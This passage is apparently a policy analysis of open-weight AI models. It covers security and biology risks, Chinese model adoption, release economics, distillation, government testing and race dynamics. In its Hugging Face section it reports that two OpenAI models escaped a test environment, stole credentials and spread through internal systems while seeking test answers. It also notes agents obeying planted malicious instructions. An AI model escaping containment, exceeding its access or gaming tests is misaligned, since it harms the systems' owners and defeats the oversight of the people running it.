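This may help the case for restricting the best models. To fix their own software, companies mostly need to find and check flaws, and Fort thinks cheap models in a well-designed system can already do much of that. Attackers also need to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Mythos was much further ahead at this than at finding flaws. Restricting the best model for a few months would then hold back attackers more than defenders. But this advantage disappears as open models improve. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*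 reports that a researcher has already used the open model Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Restrictions hindered the defenders in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company wanted an AI model to help examine a record of more than 17,000 events.

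Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, which Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) names as Claude Opus and Fable. Its staff had to submit the attacker's actual commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the record had to leave the company. It finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

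The intruders were two closed OpenAI models. They had escaped from a test environment and, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), were looking for the answers to tests OpenAI's staff had set them. So keeping the weights private did not prevent this attack, and an open Chinese model helped to clean up after it.

This is good evidence that defenders need capable models without strict refusals, but not that developers should publish their best models, since GLM-5.2 was capable enough despite being several months behind the best closed ones. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

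Closed developers could also exempt people they trust. In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals, who can now apply for three levels of access with fewer automatic blocks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This would solve the problem of refusals for anyone already approved. It wouldn't help a small company that had never applied and discovered an intruder on a Saturday, and customers would still have to send their data to Anthropic.

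### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. Protecting people from a new virus takes far longer, because a vaccine needs trials, factories and distribution. During Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, regulators authorised the first one about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for doses. A model that helped attackers and vaccine designers equally could therefore favour the attackers.

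| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for defence | Days to months | Months to years |
| What defenders gain from the same model | A lot, because they can search their own software first | Faster research, but much less help with trials and factories |
| What else an attacker needs | Little more than a computer and a target | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| Would filtering the training data help? | Probably not much | Probably more, because the dangerous knowledge is specialised |

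The third row gives the best reason to doubt the danger from biology. The altered gpt-oss still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and someone without practical skill may fail however good the instructions are. AI Frontiers adds that others, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA, can also block an attack. Özcan and colleagues want those companies to screen orders more strictly. These safeguards would help whether or not anyone publishes weights, but they would have to stop every attacker who tried.

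The last row suggests that developers could remove specialised virology from open models and still give nearly all users what they need. If that works on large models, biology would be a reason to filter open models instead of withholding them. For hacking, the better plan may be to publish more slowly, so that defenders can fix their software first.

### Amodei and his critics on open weights

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its own business. Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that banning use by American businesses would not stop misuse,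 because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei thinks open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because their developers cannot easily add safeguards, watch how people use them or withdraw them. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said his main worry was biology. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biology and alignment before release. China would have to take part for this to work, and he thinks it might, since biological weapons threaten it too. He also mentioned the modular training method as a possible way to make open models safer.

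Brookings argues that open models are not inherently less secure, because anybody can examine them. R Street makes a similar point about Linux, whose code thousands of people inspect and improve. Outside scrutiny of AI models is useful, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study them. But weights are much harder to understand than ordinary code. A developer who learns of a fault also can't recall the released model, only offer a corrected version, and someone who wants to misuse the old one will keep it.

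None of the three wants a ban, and R Street agrees that open models carry risks, though it prefers voluntary federal guidelines. They differ more over rules like Amodei's, which would set the same requirements for open and closed models but be harder for open ones to meet. If a closed model failed a safety test, its developer could add filters or limit access to vetted users and try again. The developer of an open model could only change the model itself or not publish it. Brookings warns that rules that penalise open models would favour closed ones, which Amodei's company sells.

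That doesn't make his proposal unfair, because the difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in what developers can control. It is harder to decide what to do when a test gives an unclear result. AI Frontiers would accept outside testing before release if it proved necessary, but would allow release unless there was strong evidence of an unacceptable risk. Someone more worried about a permanent mistake would want the developer to show first that the model was safe.

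### Use by hostile armed forces

An army can run published weights on an isolated network and train the model further on secret data, without any foreign company seeing its queries. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models even though their licence prohibited it. AI Frontiers, which favours open release, accepts that closed developers have the advantage of being able to suspend users such as the People's Liberation Army.

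How much an American open model would help the Chinese army depends on what other models it can get. The best open models are already Chinese, so publishing Amazon's Ergo probably gave it very little. Russia and North Korea can download the Chinese models too. Publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 would be much more serious, because it would give all three countries a better model than any they can download now.

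Amodei worries most about a model that nobody publishes. A government could train it in secret and give it only to the army for drones and to the security services for surveillance. Restricting open weights would not prevent that, so he wants to stop China from buying the chips it would need to train such a model.

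## The competitiveness arguments over open models

Many American companies think that restricting open weights would weaken the United States in its competition with China. The strongest version of their argument is that if American developers don't publish good models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones, and China will gain lasting influence over how people use AI.

In July 2026, 273 organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Microsoft that makes a milder version of the argument. It warns that "premature restrictions" on open models could "drive innovation overseas", but never mentions China. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the campaign began after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came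 close to the best American models.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, makes the claim about China more directly. It warns that Chinese models could become the starting point for developers worldwide, and that China would then shape the design, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders.

This would justify publishing American weights only if people were adopting Chinese models widely, that adoption gave China lasting influence, and the United States gained more from publishing than it lost. Many of the signatories would profit from publication whether or not the country benefited. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers, and hundreds of smaller companies save money by using the models.

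### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese developers lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. Lambert campaigns for investment in American open models, as he explains in *Towards American Truly Open Models*, but the counts come mostly from public data.

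Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests may download one small model thousands of times, while a company that serves a model to a million customers may download it once. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, accounts for 82% of the Chinese total. In another count, quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), Chinese models account for 41.4% of downloads, only five percentage points more than American ones.

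Derivatives, the modified versions of a model that people upload, are better evidence that developers are building on it. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models.

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* found that open models accounted for 19% of the tokens that American companies used but only 4% of their spending on models. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) that 89% of the open-model spending in Menlo's survey went to Chinese models. That is about 3.6% of all model spending.

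Price explains nearly all of the difference between open models' share of use and their share of spending. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. If companies buy 19% of their tokens from open models and the rest from closed ones at those prices, 4.2% of their spending goes to open models.

| Measure | Chinese share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of tracked open models, to March 2026 | 56% | Counts automated downloads |
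| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | Leaves out versions that companies keep private |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for open and closed models, November 2–8, 2026 | 55% | Covers one marketplace |
| American companies' spending on open models, September 2026 | 89% | Leaves out closed models |
| American companies' spending on all models, September 2026 | 3.6% | Gives little weight to cheap models |

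A different Chinese company also leads on each measure. Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives but got 3% of American companies' spending on open models, while Moonshot AI's Kimi got 61%. Developers seem to like small Qwen models for experiments and adaptation, and businesses pay for large Kimi models to do their work.

The popular estimate that about 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models is much weaker than it sounds. Phoenix attributes it to the U.S.-China commission, but Luong presents it as a rough estimate by one partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Data from the payments company Ramp suggest that paid use is less common among businesses generally. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of Ramp customers that bought AI paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. These figures leave out companies that run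 open models on their own computers.

Chinese models can still save a company a lot of money. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on AI than on salaries. In June 2026 it replaced Anthropic's Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model, and Phoenix reports that the switch cut Lindy's cost of running models by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half.

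Chinese companies dominate open models, which matters a lot to developers who need weights they can alter, but they are far from dominating AI as a whole. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of visits to language model websites worldwide in August 2025. That figure is now old, and it excludes the use of models inside other products.

### Whether a lead in open models lasts

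Developers have switched between open models quickly. European models, mainly those of the French company Mistral, were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024. Meta's Llama models then took the lead, peaking at 44% in August 2024, before Qwen overtook them. By February 2026 the European share was 4%. Early leads therefore probably didn't give Mistral or Meta lasting influence.

Many business customers can switch models easily because they use them without changing them. The Chinese news site Guancha reports in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) that Menlo found only 10% of AI developers do any post-training. Lindy could leave DeepSeek much as it left Anthropic.

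Switching models is harder for a company that has trained a product on top of a particular one. The American company Cursor, for example, built its programming model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It would have to repeat much of the training and testing to use a different base model. But it might also have to do this to adopt Moonshot AI's next model, and could consider an American one then.

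A good American model can still attract users. Lambert and Brand compared models' downloads with the number expected for models of similar size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had far fewer than expected.

Western companies have also released larger open models recently, although these trail the best Chinese one. The Rundown AI reported in December 2026 that Amazon had presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests and came within a percentage point of Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to each developer's own results. The Next Web reported that Mistral released Large 4, which has a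 trillion weights, in late October. It is too early to know how many developers will choose Ergo or Large 4.

Chinese influence could still do harm before users switch. Luong notes that Chinese models may censor political subjects, and that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. A company that builds on such a model may pass these faults on to its customers without noticing. These risks are a good reason to test Chinese models carefully and to have alternatives, but they don't show that China would keep its influence after a better model appeared.

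### China's two feedback loops

Luong thinks China's lead could become more durable because two feedback loops would strengthen it.

In the first loop, which is digital, a Chinese developer publishes a model, and other companies adapt it without paying to train one from scratch. The developers learn from one another's versions and produce better models, which attract more users. ByteDance, for example, built a small video-captioning model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and it became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

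The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A factory in Guangdong used AI with high-definition cameras to improve its inspections, which reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. Systems like this also produce data that isn't available on the internet. Developers can use this data to train better models, which gives more factories a reason to install AI and produce more data.

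Small open models connect the two loops, because a factory can adapt one cheaply and run it without the most advanced chips. American export controls on those chips may therefore slow the training of large models but do little to slow AI's spread through Chinese industry.

China can't keep all the benefits of the digital loop, because American developers can download and improve Qwen or Kimi too. Chinese developers also don't automatically learn from foreign users. Coinbase, for example, runs its models on its own servers, so it doesn't have to send data to Moonshot AI or Z.ai.

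The industrial loop would be harder for America to copy, but it depends more on China's factories than on where the weights come from. If Amazon publishes a better small model, factories in Guangdong can use it too. Nobody has shown how much factory data improves the next generation of models, and Luong quotes Z.ai's cofounder Tang Jie, who described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". If the industrial loop proves powerful, helping American manufacturers install AI would address it more directly than publishing weights.

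### What a developer earns from free weights

A company can profit from giving away a model if doing so leads people to buy something else. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has explained that Qwen is open and Alibaba earns money when customers train and run models on its cloud. Amazon could earn money from Ergo in the same way, and Nvidia designed its open Nemotron models to run on its own chips.

Companies without a large cloud business can sell access to their own models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Outlook Business reports that analysts expect the cost to keep most users from running it themselves. Most customers have to pay Moonshot AI or another company to run it for them.

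Moonshot AI also wants a share of what those other companies earn. The Kimi K3 weights are free to most users, but under the licence, which Willison (2026) quotes, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot AI's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in August 2026.

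Publishing a model also brings publicity, which helps a new company hire researchers and raise money. The Chinese developer MiniMax became known partly through its open models and raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong. Outsiders may fix faults in a published model or find new uses for it, and the developer can use their work in its next version.

None of this guarantees a profit. Z.ai's revenue rose almost fourfold in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan, but it lost more than 2 billion yuan. Competition also keeps prices low. Open models processed 22.5 times as many tokens as a year earlier, but their average price fell by about 70%, so spending rose only about sevenfold. Phoenix thinks cloud companies, chip makers and the consultants who install AI gained most of the profit that the model developers gave up.

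When Lindy switched to DeepSeek-V4, it paid a cloud provider for computing and paid DeepSeek nothing for the model. Some cloud providers are American, so the United States can earn money from Chinese open models as well as lose it. Lost sales are therefore a fairly weak reason to release American models openly.

### Why companies that are behind have more reason to publish

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a developer would choose to publish. In the game, each team tries to get as far ahead of its strongest rival as it can or, if it is behind, to trail by as little as possible. Publishing brings a team help from outsiders, but also gives its rivals a model to build on.

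Team *i*'s position, μᵢ, is

μᵢ = *d*ᵢ + δᵢ*a*ᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢ*a*ⱼ

Here *d*ᵢ is the position the team would reach alone, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if it publishes and 0 if it doesn't. δᵢ is what the team gains from outside help, and Δⱼᵢ is what it gains when rival *j* publishes. The team's payoff is its position, μᵢ, minus that of its strongest rival. It therefore does better by publishing when outside help advances it more than its weights advance its strongest rival.

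Suppose the leader starts at 100 points, a challenger at 90 and a third team at 60, and any team that publishes its weights gains 5 points from outside help. The leader's weights would add 12 points to either of the other teams. The challenger's would add 3 points to the leader and 10 to the third team, and the third team's would add 1 point to the leader and 2 to the challenger.

| Team | Lead over strongest rival if nobody publishes | Lead if only this team publishes | Better choice |
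|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 − 90 = 10 | 105 − 102 = 3 | Keep the weights closed |
| Challenger | 90 − 100 = −10 | 95 − 103 = −8 | Publish |
| Third team | 60 − 100 = −40 | 65 − 101 = −36 | Publish |

Publishing helps the third team more than it helps the challenger, but the challenger publishes anyway because the third team is too far behind to matter. If the leader keeps its weights closed and the other two publish, no team can do better by changing only its own decision, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

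In this example, the leader's choice reduces total progress. The three positions add up to 276 in the equilibrium, and would add up to 305 if the leader published too. But the leader would then be level with the challenger instead of seven points ahead. Mladenovic and colleagues think policies to encourage open release should take account of each team's position. A small saving on paperwork, such as the exemptions for open models in the European Union's AI Act, might persuade the third team but not the leader.

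The model leaves out money and safety, and it treats AI as a race that only one team can win, although several companies can earn billions of dollars at once. The model also assumes that every team knows what publication would be worth to its rivals, and that the benefits simply add up. In practice, a second open model might add very little if it resembled the first. The paper explains a possible motive, but it doesn't show how strong that motive is because it doesn't measure any of these benefits for real companies.

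Its prediction fits the current market fairly well, since the leaders keep their best models closed and the Chinese companies trailing them publish theirs. But Chinese developers also publish their models because they have fewer chips to serve customers with, their government supports open models, and Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. Luong does not settle whether China chose openness as a strategy or adopted it out of necessity.

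If the theory is right, Chinese developers may stop publishing their best models once they catch up. Moonshot AI has already placed tighter limits on resellers with Kimi K3 than with its earlier models. American companies that rely on free Chinese models could keep the ones they had downloaded but would need another source for new ones. This risk is a better reason to support American open models than the claim that Chinese models will dominate forever.

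### What the leader would lose

A leading developer that publishes its best model gives its rivals a finished product. Meta had done more than any other American company to popularise open weights, but Luong cites reports from late 2025 that it planned to keep its next leading model closed. One reason was reportedly its fear that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had used Llama to advance their own work.

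Publishing could also reduce the revenue that pays for training. If OpenAI published its best model under a permissive licence, cloud companies could sell access to it for little more than it costs to run. OpenAI would have to match their prices while also paying for research. It could demand a share of their revenue, as Moonshot AI does, but this would be harder to enforce against customers who ran the model privately.

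So far, cheap open models haven't stopped the leading closed developers from growing. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's combined share of companies' AI spending rose from 50% to 69% in a year, even as open models' share of use nearly doubled. Customers seem willing to pay much more for the best models when the work is difficult. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the leading companies were competing against open models several months behind their own, and would probably lose more money if they published their best ones.

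An American company could compete with Chinese open models without publishing its best model. Anthropic, for example, could have published Claude Fable 5.1 in early December 2026 and kept Fable 5.2 closed. Developers would then have had an American open model that at least matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

If Anthropic openly released an older model, it would still lose some customers who were paying for that model, and rivals might learn from it in areas where it was stronger than Kimi. The model would also have to pass any tests for misuse. But releasing a model after a delay of a few months would give away much less than releasing the newest one, and might be enough to win over developers who wanted an American base model.

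### How distillation works

Closed developers can also lose part of their lead through distillation, in which one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. It usually works like this:

1. The student's developer collects a large number of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It gives the tasks to the teacher and records the answers.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running the programs to see whether they work.
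4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student, finds its weak areas, and repeats the process with more tasks of that kind.

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers is much cheaper than training an equally good model from scratch, because the teacher's developer has already paid to find out how to produce them. The student still needs to start from a capable base model, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes.

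Having the teacher's weights makes distillation easier. To produce each word, a model calculates a probability for every possible word. It might give "river" a probability of 60% and "stream" 30%. Someone with the weights can train the student on all of these probabilities, which contain much more information than the one word the teacher produced. They can also run the teacher as often as they like without anybody blocking their account.

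But the basic method needs only the answers, which a closed developer sells to its customers. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, so a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000, a tiny part of a frontier developer's budget. Closed developers can limit how much each customer buys, hide the model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts. Chinese companies have allegedly got around such measures, and the copying is hard to detect because a single purchase of answers looks like ordinary business.

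In his July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead. Anthropic sells the models that others are copying, so it has an interest in stricter rules. If Amodei is right, an American leader that keeps its weights closed is protecting a lead of months. That makes closure less valuable than if the lead were years, though a few months could still matter a great deal to a company or a government.

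The open letter's signatories want lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which developers often use to improve their own models, from unlawful attempts to copy closed models. Amodei agrees that targeted laws and contracts are the right response. A broad ban on distillation would also hurt American companies. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western developers, including the American company Thinking Machines, use Chinese open models as teachers.

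### Depending on a few closed suppliers

Even if China published nothing, American companies might want open models to avoid depending on a few suppliers. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what American companies spend on language model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. For these three companies the total is 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, up from 2,770 a year earlier. Under America's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. New models can change the shares quickly, as Google's fall shows, but customers currently have few large suppliers to choose from.

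The letter's signatories call such suppliers "single points of failure". Anthropic's customers experienced such a failure during the 18-day shutdown that began in June 2026. A supplier could also suddenly raise its prices, or withdraw a model and force companies to rebuild their software. A company with a suitable open model ready can keep working, and can use that model to bargain for a better price even if it never switches.

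To get this protection, the company has to test the open model on its own work beforehand and have computers that can run it. For a model as large as Kimi K3, it would probably have to rent them from a cloud company. It would then still depend on an outside supplier, but it could choose among suppliers of the same model. Willison counted seven companies offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter on the day Moonshot AI published the weights.

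A Chinese open model can provide this protection just as well as an American one, unless the government stops companies from using it. Chinese models receive 89% of American companies' spending on open models. If Washington banned them today, some customers could move to Ergo or Llama, but others would probably go back to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. To ban Chinese models without making the market more concentrated, the government would first need to make sure that companies had good open models from elsewhere.

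## What open release tells rivals about each other

A government that downloads a rival's model can use it and also learn about the rival. It can measure how well the model writes software or attacks a network, and work out what the model costs to run. This information could calm a race between the United States and China, since countries that can measure each other's abilities have less reason to overestimate them. But it could also show one of them that it is about to lose its lead.

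### Four ways to learn about a rival's model

| What the rival has | What it can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Ability on any test, in private; the model's design, weaknesses and running cost | Training data, unreleased models, military versions |
| A paid service | Ability on whatever the developer allows; price and speed | Size, design, true running cost, ability behind the safeguards |
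| Published test scores | Ability on tests that the developer chose | How the model does on other tests |
| Nothing | That the developer has gone quiet | Nearly everything else |

Anyone with the weights can run as many tests as they like without the developer finding out which ones. The published files also describe the model's layout, such as how many layers of calculation it has, and engineers can use this to work out the running cost. Stored at one byte each, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, so a company would need three eight-chip servers just to load the model.

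The weights say much less about how the developer made them. A common rule of thumb for the compute used in the main round of training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

A released model's files show how many weights it has but not how much text it was trained on. If a model uses 50 billion weights for each token, training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take four times as many, but the files would be the same size.

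A customer of a paid service learns less, because the developer decides which questions the model will answer. A Chinese laboratory that tested Claude's hacking ability this way would meet the same safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026, and would probably underestimate the model. The customer also sees only the price, not what the model costs to run, and a company may set its price below cost to win business.

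### How American officials test Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), regularly tests Chinese models. The department has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and checking them for hidden malicious behaviour.

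In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on its own rented chips. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to make sure that it had set the model up properly. It had also committed itself to a list of nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. These are some of the results:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
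|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private test) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Overall score | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI calculated the overall scores with a method from school testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

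CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. But on DeepSeek's own published scores, the model looked about level with closed models that were only two months old. The models were nearly equal in science and mathematics, where the questions were public, and far apart on the private tests.

Having the weights also lets officials look for weaknesses. In its first study of DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI tested three of the company's models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. A government that found such a flaw in a model used by a foreign army could practise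 exploiting it without the army knowing.

Officials could test Kimi K3 less thoroughly without its weights. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights later that month. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They ran only a few tests because of the way the model was hosted, and they based their overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made it less certain than the scores of other models. UK AISI postponed its usual tests until it could get the weights.

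The early results still showed a clear gap. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

For these tests, the American companies switched off the filters on their closed models. Chinese officials are unlikely to get that kind of help. Because Chinese companies release their models openly, Washington can therefore learn much more about Chinese models than Beijing can about American ones.

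American officials don't publish everything they learn. In an August 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked why CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

### Why a release sets only a minimum

Rivals can test a published model to learn the minimum its developer is capable of. The developer may have a better model it hasn't released, and the tests may understate what the published model can do.

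CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI tested the model by downloading its weights and never used Z.ai's own service. The model scored 21.4% on the hacking test ExploitBench. The following month Z.ai announced the much stronger GLM-5.3, built on the same base model. Tests of GLM-5.2 could not have shown officials that this was coming. Small choices in how the model was run also affected its results. CAISI found that mathematics scores dropped by 5–10% if it left out a form of instructions that Z.ai recommends.

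Developers also keep their best models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources and reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and some may want a pause in development, and nobody outside the companies can check their claims. Chinese developers could be doing the same. Even a perfect test of the published Kimi K3.1 Pro would not reveal whether Moonshot AI had kept a better model for its own researchers or for the army.

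Outsiders sometimes try to fill this gap by estimating how much compute a company uses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He thinks better methods account for most of the recent progress.

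Developers who overestimate a rival's compute will miss how good its methods are. If Chinese analysts thought a Claude model had taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations when it had really taken 10²⁶, they would conclude that they needed five times as many chips to match it, when they really needed better training methods. Kaplan has now corrected that mistake. He revealed no methods, but he told every trailing developer that a model near the frontier doesn't need an enormous training run.

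backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Kaplan's figure is also a problem for treaties that rely on counting chips. A commenter replied that Kaplan was writing about most of the models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

### Three misjudged rivals

Governments made similar mistakes about nuclear weapons, although they had spies and, later, satellites.

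Georgy Flyorov, the physicist who warned Stalin about the missing fission articles, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no responses and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. He was right, and American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers. But the missing articles didn't show how far the Americans had got or which method they were using, and the Soviets learned that from spies.

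If a leading Chinese company suddenly stopped publishing weights, American analysts would have the same difficulty working out why. The company might have a secret military contract, or it might have caught up with its rivals and want to charge for its models. A rival that wrongly assumed there was a military contract could start a race in response to a business decision.

The Allies made the opposite mistake about Germany, whose project was much smaller than they believed. They knew that Germany had discovered fission, had Werner Heisenberg and other excellent physicists, held uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and was getting heavy water, a reactor material, from Norway. They inferred a programme like their own, but the German army had decided by 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, found some evidence of this when he looked up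 lists of German university lectures and saw that most physicists were still teaching in their usual places. That wasn't enough to rule out a bomb, and the Allies became confident only after an American team captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944.

German scientists were just as wrong about the Allies. Ten of them were interned in an English country house when they heard about Hiroshima, and several at first refused to believe the news because they had assumed they were ahead.

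In the late 1950s the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American intelligence estimate from early 1960 forecast 140 to 200 long-range missiles on launchers by mid-1961. After the first spy satellites returned photographs, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961, though the true number was probably four.

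The arms race continued after better information ended this "missile gap". The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 an American official announced that the Soviet Union was far behind, and a year later Khrushchev was secretly putting missiles in Cuba. Many historians think one of his motives was to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

Such an error would be harder to correct in AI. Satellites could count launchers, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. They fear that two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 role-playing games in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. The organisers came to believe that people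 with only public information would probably misread the real situation. They also saw companies in the games stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. These are the organisers' impressions of games they designed themselves, so they are suggestive at most.

### A race between two teams

With better information, the Allies would not have feared a German bomb that did not exist. But better information does not always make a race safer, because a government may learn that its rival really is close. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

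In the model, each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

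With two teams, the best choices are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *s* = μ / 2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses *s* = (its lead) / *e*.

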